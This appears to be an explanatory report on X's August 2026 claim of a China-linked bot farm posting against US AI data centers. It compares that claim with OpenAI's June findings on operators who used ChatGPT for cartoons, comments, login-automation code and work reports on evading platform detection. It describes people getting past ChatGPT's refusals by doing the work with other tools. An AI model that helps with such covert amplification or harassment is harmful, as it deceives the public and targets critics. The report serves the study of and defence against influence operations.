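# X's August 2026 report of a China-linked bot farm posting against US AI data centers

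## Fake account networks and the dispute over data centers

On 27 August 2026, the social media platform X announced that its Safety team had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted against AI data centers in the United States. In a statement quoted in the Fox Business article *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, X said the posts blamed data centers for rising household electricity prices and a strained power grid, and some included AI-generated cartoons of data-center operators enriching themselves at the public's expense. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had reported in June on users, probably in China, who appear to have produced some of the same posts. The significance of the accounts is disputed. Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched for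 the posts and concluded that no real people had seen them, as The Next Web reported in *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, objected that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. Elon Musk, who owns X, has other companies that rely on data centers.

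### Influence operations, inauthentic accounts and bot farms

An influence operation is an organized effort to sway a public debate, in this case by people who hide who they are. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines such operations as covert when the operators conceal their identity or intentions, whether or not their message is false. In the Russian case, operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a website that presented itself as a community of experts in Israel. OpenAI sampled 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 had come from elsewhere on the internet. Some were real scholarship credited to the wrong author. A reader could have learned something true from such an article and still been misled about who was publishing it and why.

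An inauthentic account is a social media account that misrepresents who runs it or why. For example, an account run by an employee of a contractor in China posing as a retired nurse in Ohio would be inauthentic. Anonymity alone does not make an account inauthentic, and X allows pseudonyms. *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026), OpenAI's June report on posts against data centers, describes ChatGPT users who wrote as Americans from various backgrounds while prompting the model in Simplified Chinese.

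A bot farm is a large stock of inauthentic accounts under common control. Strictly, a bot is an account that software runs, but people also use the word for accounts that paid workers run by hand, and many operations combine the two. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes a mostly automated network of at least 686 X accounts. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, wrote more than 130,000 posts for the network in the months before the 2024 US elections. Some posts showed that a model had written them, such as a reply to Senator Sherrod Brown that contained the words "I'm an AI language model trained by OpenAI". Somebody still seems to have picked banner pictures by hand to match the profile pictures.

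Other operations need far more labor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". The reports pointed to at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own systems. The people behind the data center posts typed prompts themselves but also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. X did not specify whether people or programs ran its 200,000 accounts, so the number gives little idea of the effort involved. A large staff could run a farm of that size, and perhaps a few people with good scripts could too.

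Accounts under common control can also do different jobs. Suppose one operator has 20 accounts. Three of them each post a cartoon about electricity bills. The other 17 like and repost all three cartoons, and a few add replies complaining about their own bills. The three posts now have 102 likes and reposts between them before anyone outside the network has read them. Liking, reposting or replying to a post to make it look more popular or reach more people is called amplification. Readers may take the counts as a sign that many neighbors agree, and the platform's software may also rank the posts higher in people's feeds because of them. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes an operation of this sort that OpenAI disrupted during Ghana's 2024 presidential election. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write comments on their own posts, so that the posts appeared to have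 an audience.

The accounts in Linvill and Warren's study had an average of about 24 followers, most of them apparently fake, so the operators posted only replies to genuine users' posts, where strangers would come across them. A typical reply drew several dozen views, and the accounts received roughly one like for every 40 posts. OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and thought the difference was more likely due to the accounts' existing followings than to the text.

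### X's Authenticity policy

X's *Authenticity* policy (2025) sets rules for accounts, behavior and content. The account rules ban creating or mass-registering accounts that mislead others about their source, identity or popularity. An invented person with a stolen or AI-generated profile photo breaks these rules if the purpose is to deceive. One user may run up to ten accounts for different purposes, but may not use them to post substantially the same material, promote a hashtag or boost one another. The behavior rules ban bulk posting, selling accounts, and trading or paying for likes, reposts and follows. The content rules deal with manipulated or misleadingly presented media that may deceive people or lead to harm.

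An account can break the policy while posting only true statements, because only the content rules depend on whether the material is misleading. For example, a contractor abroad might run 30 accounts as Ohio homeowners, each linking to the same accurate newspaper story about power prices. The contractor would break the policy by inventing the homeowners, duplicating the posts and running three times the permitted number of accounts, even though the story is accurate. A real homeowner in Ohio who posts a wrong figure under her own name breaks none of the account rules. Fifty real homeowners who agree to post on the same evening do not break them either, because X expressly allows people to coordinate authentically for or against a cause.

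The distinction applies to the data center posts. OpenAI found that the operators attached links to legitimate news stories, and X called the debate legitimate and did not call any of the posts' claims false. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, which sets the equivalent rules for Facebook and Instagram, also applies "agnostic of content or ideology". A breach of such rules shows how the operator behaved, but determining whether data centers raise household bills requires evidence about electricity markets.

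X can lock an account until the user supplies a phone number or solves a puzzle, keep posts out of search results and recommendations, or suspend the account. Its policy prescribes permanent suspension at first detection for severe violations. Researchers call a platform's removal of a whole network of accounts a takedown. Renée DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that platforms used to follow many takedowns by giving the removed posts to outside researchers. She did this work at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. The researchers asked whom the accounts had impersonated, how they had coordinated and whether anybody had paid attention. DiResta's group adopted the rule that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact," because sometimes the main finding was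 that an alarming network had posted for months without reaching anyone.

### AI data centers and why people object to them

A data center is a building that houses many computers and the equipment that stores data, connects the machines and cools them. Companies use AI data centers mainly to train AI models and run them for users. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Energy demand from AI* that computers use about 60% of the electricity in modern data centers, though the share varies widely. Cooling uses about 7% at efficient large sites and over 30% at less efficient ones.

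AI needs so much power because training a model or answering millions of users keeps many specialized chips busy at once, and operators pack those chips tightly. By 2027, a single server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households and give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A traditional data center uses 10 to 25 megawatts. A large AI site can use more than 100 megawatts, which the IEA equates with the use of 100,000 households, and the largest site under construction at the time of its analysis could use as much as 2 million households.

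Electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025, even though the IEA estimates that the energy required for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. More people are using AI, and newer uses such as generating video or carrying out long tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a short written answer.

Data centers still use a modest share of the world's electricity, about 1.5% in 2024, but they cluster in particular places. A developer can have one running in two or three years, while the power plants and lines to serve it usually take longer to build. A region can therefore run short of electricity and face a dispute over who should pay for new supply.

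Opponents of data centers object to more than bills and the grid. In an April 2026 survey reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, Gallup asked people to give their reasons in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned resource use, with 18% naming water, which many sites need for cooling, and another 18% naming energy. Pollution, including noise, came up in 16% of answers. About one opponent in five worried about local life, including traffic and the loss of land for other uses, and a similar share raised economic costs such as higher utility bills and taxpayer subsidies. According to Fox Business, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has argued that the concerns stem less from water and power than from distrust of the big technology companies. X's description of the Chinese posts mentions electricity prices, grid strain and profiteering, but not water,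 noise or land.

In March 2026, months before X's announcement, Gallup found that 71% of Americans, including majorities in every party group, opposed having an AI data center in their area.

### What an AI company and a social platform can observe

OpenAI and X saw the posts at different stages. An AI company can watch an operation while its operators are making the material. It holds the prompts they type, the text and images the model returns, and any documents they upload. It can also see when they work and whether they connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location. OpenAI does not allow access from China, so the operators behind the data center posts used VPNs. They also had ChatGPT edit their work reports, some of which discussed how to keep fake accounts active and have them interact to amplify a message.

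Details in prompts can help show where a user is. In another case from its February 2026 report, OpenAI found users drafting emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The company inferred that they were in mainland China because they wrote their prompts in simplified characters, which are typically used there, while Hong Kong typically uses traditional ones.

An AI company cannot track generated material once a user copies it out of the chat. Its investigators have to search the public internet for matching words or pictures, and they may find nothing. In 2025 OpenAI reported that it could not find any posted copies of comments that one Chinese group had generated about dissident organizations. Operators can also use other tools. In October 2025 ChatGPT refused to help a user plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. Later that month the user returned with a status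 report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Such reports may also be inaccurate, since the people who write them may be trying to impress a superior or a client.

A social platform sees what happens after the material leaves the chat. X has the posts, the responses to them, and non-public records of users' IP addresses, login patterns, devices and the links between accounts. Two hundred accounts that appear unrelated on the public site, with different names, faces and home towns, might all log in from the same few phones. But X does not see the prompts, rejected drafts or work reports unless somebody shares them.

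Both kinds of record can inform attribution, the judgement of where an operation took place, who ran it and on whose behalf. Some parts of that judgement can be much stronger than others. DiResta notes that technical signals might give a platform confidence that a network operated from China without establishing who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it. Outside researchers lack those signals, but they can compare public activity across several platforms. In her experience, their evidence sometimes supported a platform's description of a network and sometimes did not.

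Companies can learn more by sharing their findings. After OpenAI banned accounts that were writing messages for a romance scam, it shared what it had found with other companies, and Meta's own investigation then pointed to a newly established scam compound in Cambodia. Outsiders can compare the data center posts themselves because X and OpenAI both published examples. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* reports that illustrations in the posts X displayed in August had also appeared in OpenAI's June report.

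## What X announced and what it left out

X's Global Government Affairs account published the announcement on the night of 27 August, in a single post of about 120 words with several screenshots attached. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* includes the full text. Four of the six sentences describe what the Safety team found, and the other two are general remarks about open debate and X's rules.

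### The wording of the statement

X wrote that it had investigated "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts involved in influence operations". "Suspected" could apply to "Chinese", to "inauthentic", or to both. X went on to call the accounts a bot farm without qualification, so the doubt probably concerns the connection to China. X also did not say whether "Chinese" meant that a government office ran the accounts or, for example, that a private company in China ran them for a paying client. The post did not mention the Chinese government.

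The 200 accounts that posted about AI and energy policy make up about 0.1% of the farm, which X put at "approximately 200,000 accounts". The share would still round to 0.1% if the farm had 180,000 or 220,000 accounts. X did not write "approximately" before the 200, but such a round number may also be an estimate. The other accounts were part of the data center campaign only if they supported it, for example by amplifying its posts, and X did not say that they did.

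X removes far more fake accounts than the 200,000 in this farm. X executive Wifredo Fernández told British members of parliament that the platform suspended 800 million accounts in 2024 for platform manipulation and spam (Cluley, 2026, *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year*). That is an average of about 2.2 million a day. At that rate, X would suspend 200,000 accounts in a little over two hours, and 200 in about eight seconds. Most of the 800 million were presumably ordinary spam, and a single farm of 200,000 may still be unusual. Fernández named Russia as the most active state manipulator of the platform, followed by Iran and China.

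X said the 200 accounts posted "in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate", but it did not say that they had manipulated the debate or that anyone had read their posts. In keeping with its Authenticity policy, X objected to how the accounts posted, not to their opinions. It said only that the posts "contained claims" about household prices and the grid, without saying whether those claims were true.

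Some of these qualifications disappeared as the news spread. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an AI incident monitor whose AI-generated summaries do not represent its official views. The OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026) has "manipulates" in its title where X wrote "could manipulate". Its summary also calls the posts "misinformation", a word X did not use.

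### The sample posts

Fox Business describes one of the screenshots as a comic strip titled "DATA CENTERS GET SUBSIDIZED WHILE WE FOOT THE BILL!" A line at the bottom reads "ELECTRICITY RATEPAYERS GET STUCK WITH THE COST!" Ratepayers are a utility's customers. The strip complains about both public subsidies for the companies and household bills, but X's text mentioned only the bills. TechSpot noted that at least two of the images also appear in OpenAI's June report.

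The screenshots also showed the hashtag "capacityauction", which refers to an auction in which a grid operator pays power suppliers to be available in a future year. Several of the posts Linvill later found under the hashtag linked to local news about an auction held by PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC. This is an obscure subject for a social media campaign. Unlike the cartoons, posts about the auction required some knowledge of electricity markets for a reader to see the connection to a household bill.

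One sample linked to an article about data centers in the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a local news website. David Higgins II, who owns and publishes the site, told the Washington Free Beacon that it had not paid for, authorized or arranged any promotion by the accounts. He said the site had no relationship with the accounts and did not know who ran them. He also said he could not control how others, including "bad actors", shared articles that anyone could read.

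Nothing in X's statement contradicts the site's publisher. X did not accuse the site of anything, and anyone can link to a public article without the publisher's help. An operator posing as a local resident has an obvious reason to link to a real local outlet, because the link makes the account look more local. Still, the screenshot put a small news site's name in a story about a Chinese bot farm, and the publisher had to explain himself to a national outlet.

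X chose the screenshots and did not say how many posts the 200 accounts had made or how many of those contained links or cartoons. Its few examples cannot show what was typical of the accounts. Linvill's larger collection is mostly links, with some cartoons, but he found it by searching for the hashtag in X's screenshots. He could easily have missed posts by the same accounts that were on other subjects or didn't use the hashtag.

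### The missing information

X did not list the accounts or name an operator. Researchers therefore could not look up when the accounts had joined, whom they had followed or what else they had posted, except for accounts they could recover by other means. X also did not explain why it regarded 200,000 accounts as one farm. Its evidence might be anything from similar usernames to shared devices, which would be far more convincing.

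X did not say why it suspected a link to China. It could have described the kind of evidence it had without revealing details. For example, it could have said that the accounts had logged in from Chinese internet addresses, which would help locate the operators, or that the operators had used the same phones as an earlier network, which might help identify them. Readers who know only that the accounts were "suspected Chinese" cannot tell how far to trust the suspicion.

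X also left out dates, including when its investigation began and when it identified the accounts. The posts that Linvill found were from January, but a reader could reasonably have assumed that the posts were recent, because X made its announcement about ten weeks before the midterm elections, when data centers were a prominent campaign issue.

X gave no figure for reach, which is harder to excuse because it counts the views on every post and shows the count to users. It could easily have added up the views for 200 accounts. X's own announcement had 3.2 million views when The Next Web reported on it on 1 September.

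X also did not say what the other 199,800 accounts had been doing. DiResta asked whether the 200 accounts were a dedicated campaign against data centers or part of a much larger spam operation in which data centers were one theme. Somebody running a dedicated campaign would have chosen the subject and assigned accounts to it, while 200 accounts in a spam operation covering hundreds of subjects might have posted about data centers mainly because they were in the news that week.

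X could reasonably withhold login records and device data, since these could show the operators how it had connected their accounts and what to avoid next time. It has a much weaker case for withholding the dates of the posts, the number of views or a general description of the other accounts, since none of those would reveal how it had made the connection.

X released much more in an earlier case, when it was still called Twitter. DiResta recalls that on 26 October 2022, the day before Musk bought the company, Twitter gave a group of outside researchers the posts of six inauthentic networks that had targeted that year's midterm elections. Twitter's staff had linked three of the networks to China and three to Iran. Six days later, the Stanford Internet Observatory and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published an analysis of the networks' behavior and the limits of Twitter's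 attribution. They counted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, or 84%, had received no likes. The most successful tweet drew 31,303 responses. Twitter's head of trust and safety promoted the analysis, and Musk reposted him.

With similar data from the August case, researchers could have measured the audience of all 200 accounts within days, but Linvill had to start from a hashtag in a picture.

### Whether X suspended the accounts

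X closed its post by saying that it takes attempts to undermine the platform seriously and that it will "suspend accounts that violate our Authenticity policy". This describes X's general practice, not what happened to the accounts in this case. X's policy also allows lighter measures, so X does not necessarily suspend every account it identifies.

Several outlets nevertheless reported that X had removed the whole farm. Craig Hale's TechRadar article, *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, treats X's closing sentence as an announcement that it had suspended the offenders. Crowdfund Insider's *China Bots Identified as Fomenting Dissent in the US on X* reads the sentence the same way. SC Media's *X uncovers 200000 Chinese bot accounts targeting AI debate* reports that X suspended a network of roughly 200,000 accounts, and refers readers to TechRadar for further coverage. Berrien's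 Daily Wire article, *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy*, says that X had "uncovered and dismantled" the operation. None of the four offers evidence of a suspension beyond X's statement, so their agreement does not make the claim more likely to be true.

Axios reported in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* that it was unclear what action, if any, X would take, and that X had not responded to its request for comment. The headline goes well beyond X's findings, but on this point the article is more careful than most of the coverage. DiResta thought X had "vaguely" "implied" a takedown, although she also called the announcement a "takedown" elsewhere in her essay.

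Linvill's search provides some independent evidence. Using a Clemson platform that keeps data from suspended X accounts, he identified at least 59 that had posted about data centers. The Next Web reported that each had posted two or three times before X suspended it, according to a spreadsheet he gave Business Insider. If all 59 are among X's 200, X suspended at least about 30% of the accounts it described, probably early in the year. The August statement would then have been, at least in part, a late disclosure of months-old suspensions.

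X may also have suspended the remaining 141 accounts. But a search of stored data from suspended accounts could have missed any that were still active, and Linvill looked for only one hashtag. No public evidence shows whether X suspended all, some or none of the other 199,800 accounts.

TechRadar also wrote in its headline that the farm had posted to "thousands of followers", but Hale gave no follower count in the article and pointed out that X released no figures for engagement or reach. Berrien, unlike X, called the claims "viral". The accounts Linvill found had no engagement.

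X was more explicit about enforcement on 14 October 2026, when it set out its measures for the midterms and said it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts. *X suspends 13,000 accounts, alleging foreign influence ahead of US midterms* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post, connects the accounts to three suspected operations linked to Iran, Russia and China. X said the networks had used fake accounts to post and amplify political content about candidates and public figures "across the political spectrum", and that it had found them through "proactive sweeps and investigations". According to Sunil's *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (2026), X did not disclose how many accounts it had linked to each country.

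In the passages these two reports quote, X mentioned neither data centers nor the August bot farm. The 13,000 accounts cannot be the whole farm, which was about 15 times as large, and X did not say whether any of them were part of it. X does not appear to have published anything more about the farm by early December 2026.

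## How the posts were made with ChatGPT

X did not explain how the operators had produced their posts. OpenAI had described much of the process eleven weeks earlier, on 10 June 2026, in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), where PRC means the People's Republic of China. The company had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that likely originated in China, which it treated as separate operations. It named the group that wrote about data centers "Data Center Bandwagon" because the operators had joined an argument that Americans were already having. An OpenAI official told reporters that this appeared to be the first time the company had seen a China-linked operation use its models on the subject, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026).

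OpenAI's report gives no dates for the data center posts. Business Insider's *OpenAI Suspects China-Linked Campaign Tried to Sway Data Center Debate* (2026) places the campaign between roughly late 2025 and early 2026, and Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) dates it to "this past winter". The posts Linvill found are from January, which fits both date ranges. OpenAI called the campaign small and short but did not say how many ChatGPT accounts it banned or how many comments and pictures they generated.

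### From a newspaper story to a post on X

OpenAI's main example, a comic strip about a capacity auction, covers the whole process, although OpenAI did not trace any single post through every step.

The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese through a VPN. They asked for comic strips based on a legitimate regional newspaper's reporting on prices in a grid operator's capacity auction. OpenAI did not name the newspaper or the grid operator. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans China-linked ChatGPT accounts* connects the request to the dispute over prices at PJM, and the local news links in the posts Linvill recovered also suggest a link to that dispute.

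The operators also asked ChatGPT for short comments in English. The comments were to focus on rising capacity prices, present them as a consequence of peak electricity demand, attribute the new demand to data centers and AI applications, and argue that ordinary households would end up paying. The operators had already settled on this message and needed ChatGPT mainly for fluent English and for the drawings.

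Such instructions can produce misleading comments from an accurate news story. Suppose, for example, that a newspaper reports that auction prices have doubled and quotes an official who gives two reasons, new data centers and the closure of old power plants. An operator pastes in the story and asks for ten comments about data centers and household costs. One of them might read, "So my family pays more because some AI company needs servers?" None of the ten mentions the power plants. Each comment has some basis in the article, and a reader who follows the link will find a real story about the price increase, but the comments give only one of the two causes. OpenAI paraphrased the operators' prompts instead of publishing them, so outsiders cannot check how far the real comments departed from the newspaper's account.

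The cartoons were blunter. They show company bosses and robots hauling away sacks of cash while the public pays for AI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026). In *OpenAI: 'Likely' Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT*, CyberScoop's reporter found some of the two operations' images clunky or too direct, and thought they showed little familiarity with English or with what spreads online. ChatGPT can write good English, so some of the clumsiness may have come from what the operators asked for.

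The operators also had ChatGPT add text to existing, generic images of the electricity market to support the idea that ordinary people were subsidizing AI infrastructure. OpenAI published one example, showing the original image of a data center and the edited version that a likely inauthentic account had posted on X. Anyone could have made the edit in a few minutes with ordinary software, but having one program write the caption and add it to the picture is convenient for someone who does not write English comfortably.

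A set of likely inauthentic accounts then posted the comments and images on X. They added links to legitimate news stories about the capacity auctions and data centers' power use, along with hashtags such as #capacityauction, #datacenters and #datacentersuccess. Few members of the public would search for #capacityauction. #datacentersuccess is odder, because it sounds like praise for the data centers that the posts were attacking. OpenAI did not explain it. It may have been a mistake, or the operators may have hoped to reach people reading good news about the industry.

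OpenAI matched text and images from ChatGPT to posts on X, but it did not say whether the people who typed the prompts also ran the X accounts. They may have handed finished batches to colleagues. The same question came up in a Russian case in OpenAI's February 2026 report, where the company said it could not confirm how the generated text had reached the accounts that posted it. A ChatGPT user in that case had generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts.

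### The invented Americans

OpenAI did not describe the invented Americans behind the data center posts in detail, but it listed the characters that the operators used for a different task. In that task, they posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, and as workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors. They asked ChatGPT to write messages to a YouTuber, encouraging a former Chinese police officer who now lives in the United States to talk about the failures of American policy and expose the country's "dark side". OpenAI did not say that the same characters appeared in the data center posts, but some may have, since a mother or a clerk could plausibly complain about an electricity bill.

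OpenAI thought the approach to the YouTuber was new. An operator who criticizes the United States from an invented account has to find readers. If a dozen apparent fans persuade a YouTuber to take up the subject, a real person delivers the criticism to an existing audience. A former police officer from China who criticizes life in America would also be more persuasive than an anonymous account with no history. The YouTuber and the officer would not need to know who had suggested the subject, and might sincerely believe what they said about it.

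OpenAI named neither of them and did not report whether the operators sent the messages or whether anyone acted on them. The episode is therefore evidence of what the operators wanted to try. It also shows that they had more than one way of spreading criticism of the United States, and that their complaints went beyond electricity.

### Clerical work and work reports

Much of the operators' use of ChatGPT was office work. They had it extract usernames from text, add the X or YouTube web address in front of each one, remove hyperlinks and format data for worksheets. For example, an operator might paste in 40 usernames and get back 40 full addresses, ready for a spreadsheet. OpenAI did not say whose usernames these were. They could have belonged to people the operators planned to approach, or to the operators' own accounts. A contractor would have good reason to list its own accounts if it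 had to show a client what its staff had done.

The team probably requested the login code to save time, since logging in and out of many accounts by hand is slow. The request suggests that they expected to run more accounts than they could comfortably manage themselves. OpenAI did not report how well the code worked or whether anyone used it.

The third kind of office work was writing reports. The operators asked ChatGPT to generate, polish and edit reports on their own activities. In these, they said they wanted credible accounts that would last and attractive content that would reach more people in the regions they were targeting. One report, specifically about Facebook, recommended giving each invented person a recognizable character through posts about lifestyle, current affairs and professional matters. It also proposed combining ordinary posts with Facebook advertisements, and testing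 different topics and formats on different audiences. The reports also discussed how to keep the platforms from noticing that the accounts were connected.

The data center accounts on X look much less sophisticated than these plans. The accounts Linvill recovered had posted only two or three times each before X suspended them, which is hardly enough to establish a daily life. X may have caught them before the operators developed them further. The Facebook report may also have described what the team hoped to do, or what it wanted a client to think it could do. Business Insider reported that OpenAI had found posts from the campaign on Facebook as well as X, but OpenAI's published examples of the data center posts all come from X.

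The office work probably did more to expose the operators than the posts did. Thousands of Americans, or a curious user in China, might ask ChatGPT for a cartoon about electricity bills, but very few people would ask it to edit a report on how to build convincing fake personas on Facebook. Because the same accounts made both kinds of request, OpenAI had reason to see the cartoons as part of an organized effort. It concluded that the operators were likely a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial-level government clients.

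### Dissidents and the model's refusals

The operators wrote mainly for Americans, but also for Chinese people living abroad. Some of this writing harassed critics of the Chinese government. The best-known target is Li Ying, an artist who lives in Milan. China Heritage's *Xi Jinping's Empire of Tedium* describes his X account, "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", as a globally popular clearing house for news from inside China.

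The operators first asked ChatGPT for publicly available information about Li, then for short comments insulting him to direct at the X account his team runs. OpenAI's models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. The operators also tried to harass the political commentators Lu Yiheng and Xu Chi, and an account called @SydneyDaddy1. OpenAI did not say whether the models refused those requests too, or whether the operators later wrote the insults about Li without ChatGPT.

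Others had targeted Li before. In May 2024, the human rights group Safeguard Defenders published an investigation into Beijing's attempts to silence him. OpenAI said in its February 2026 report that the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had written about efforts to harass Li's account. The company's investigators then found an X account that had replied nine times to one of Li's tweets over five days in January 2025. Some replies insulted him and Safeguard Defenders, and some accused them of being foreign spies. The investigators also found several accounts on the social media platform Bluesky that appeared to impersonate him. Li's X account was still active at the end of November 2025.

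The common target does not show that the same people were behind both efforts, because Li is prominent enough that several teams could have targeted him independently. But somebody interested only in American energy policy seems to have little reason to insult an artist in Milan. The combination makes more sense if the operators were working on assignments from clients, and data centers were one of these.

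OpenAI reported no refusals of the requests for data center cartoons and comments. A model can recognize an insult aimed at a named person as an attack from the wording of the request. But a consumer group, a teacher or an angry homeowner might want a comic strip about electricity prices, and a model that refused to draw it would be refusing ordinary political speech. The deception came later, when somebody posted the strip under a false identity, so a model would have to detect it from other clues, such as work reports in the same account. The request for help planning the campaign against Takaichi, which the model refused, contained such clues because the user's plan included fake accounts.

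The Takaichi case suggests that a refusal also has limited effect when the user has other ways to do the work. In the data center case, OpenAI eventually banned the accounts, but the operators had already obtained their cartoons and posted some of them.

### The "Tech and Tariffs" accounts

OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a second group of accounts, which worked on trade and technology. Their users generated short English comments and cartoons accusing the United States of seeking to dominate technology and write its rules. They asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but not China or its leader, Xi Jinping. In one, Trump saws through a ladder while standing on it, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026). The same users requested material in Italian, Japanese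 and Traditional Chinese, and large batches of Chinese comments, some of which repeated antisemitic tropes. One user called their own accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. Users also asked ChatGPT to design a system for monitoring what "key persons" said online. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it.

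The ChatGPT users behind the tariff posts often wrote in terms associated with China's public security system, for example when they requested assessments of the risks from protests or petitions. OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to. It also linked their posts to X accounts that falsely claimed hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data. Those accounts did not appear to have used ChatGPT for their text, so OpenAI relied on public behavior to make the link, such as reposting the same material and quoting the same unrelated tweet within a few hours. None of this helps identify the people who made the data center cartoons. The two groups shared some habits, including prompts in Simplified Chinese, VPN use and requests for work reports, but many unconnected teams in China could share those.

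News coverage sometimes confused the two cases. OpenAI had compared the false stories about stolen user data to earlier attacks on mining companies outside China, because both sets of accounts had targeted a particular company in an industry that Beijing considered important. In 2022, Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China network of inauthentic accounts, denigrated Lynas Rare Earths over its plans for a plant in Texas. Rare earths are metals used in magnets and electronics, and China dominates the market for them. The Next Web applied OpenAI's comparison to the data center campaign instead, although OpenAI described that campaign's posts as complaints about data centers in general.

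### The choice of an American model

Both groups used an American company's AI to criticize American technology policy, which OpenAI called "ironic". OpenAI said it could not determine why they did so. The choice is a little puzzling because good Chinese models were available. Many are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, where no outside company can read the prompts. The user linked to law enforcement in the February report claimed that teams in one province had tried two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

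The operators may have chosen ChatGPT because they thought it wrote more natural English or drew better comics. A small contractor may also have lacked the computers to run a large model, or the staff may have been used to ChatGPT. The operators might have thought the convenience was worth the risk of losing an account.

The operators may also have used Chinese models for other parts of the job. Influence operations do combine tools. In another case from February, a user promoting Russia's interests in Africa asked ChatGPT to write instructions for Google's Gemini, and later posted a picture that appeared to have come from Gemini and that ChatGPT had modified. If the data center team did the same, it could have made many more posts than OpenAI found.

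## How far X's findings confirm OpenAI's

X and OpenAI almost certainly found some of the same posts. But X's announcement confirms OpenAI's findings less strongly than a second investigation normally would, because X may have started from the examples OpenAI published in June and gave no evidence about who ran the accounts. X also did not address OpenAI's claim that the operators were linked to a contractor with government clients, and OpenAI did not address X's claim that the accounts belonged to a farm of 200,000.

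### Whether both companies saw the same operation

The artwork is the best evidence that X and OpenAI found the same operation. Engadget found the same illustrations in X's samples and in OpenAI's report, and at least two images match, according to TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026). An image generator usually draws a different picture each time, even from the same prompt, so two groups making images separately would be very unlikely to produce the same comic strip.

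One team could have copied the other's pictures, though. In its tariff case, OpenAI found that an X account that had posted a ChatGPT cartoon of President Trump had also posted images of the Philippine president previously shared by accounts in another Chinese operation. OpenAI called this overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection between the two operations". By the same standard, a couple of shared cartoons would not prove that X and OpenAI had seen the same operation.

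Other matches make copying less likely. OpenAI listed #capacityauction among the operators' hashtags, and the same obscure tag appears in X's screenshots. OpenAI also described links to legitimate news stories and a request based on a regional newspaper's reporting. One of X's samples linked to the Southern Maryland Chronicle, but OpenAI did not name the newspaper, so outsiders can't tell whether it was the same one. The posts Linvill found under the hashtag date from January, when the users OpenAI described were active. A stranger would have had to copy the pictures, the hashtag and the habit of linking to local news from accounts with hardly any followers. A colleague or business partner of the original team could have done this much more easily.

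The shared themes are weaker evidence, because a cartoon of a robot carrying off a family's savings isn't a sign of a Chinese operator. Both companies described complaints about household bills and greedy data center owners, but many Americans make the same complaints, and some people post AI cartoons about them for money. A week before OpenAI's report, the technology publication 404 Media had described content farms using AI-generated images to make memes against data centers, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs*.

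The two companies also used nearly the same words. X wrote that the accounts could "manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". OpenAI had written in June of an attempt to "manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and wider tech policies", and Ben Nimmo, a principal investigator at OpenAI, had used much the same phrase with journalists. X's writers had probably read OpenAI's report or the coverage of it, which makes X's finding look less independent. The shared wording isn't evidence that the same people ran both networks, since X could have borrowed the phrase to describe an unrelated one.

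Linvill said the two cases were "very, very clearly connected", The Next Web reported. He also said that some of the posts X displayed, not just their pictures, had appeared in OpenAI's report. A post belongs to a single account, so if he is right, both companies were looking at a few of the same accounts. DiResta was more careful and wrote that OpenAI had exposed "what looks like some of the same exact network". Her wording allows for a partial overlap, which fits the evidence better. X counted 200 accounts, but OpenAI referred only to "a set" of accounts, so the two groups might be identical or share only a handful of accounts.

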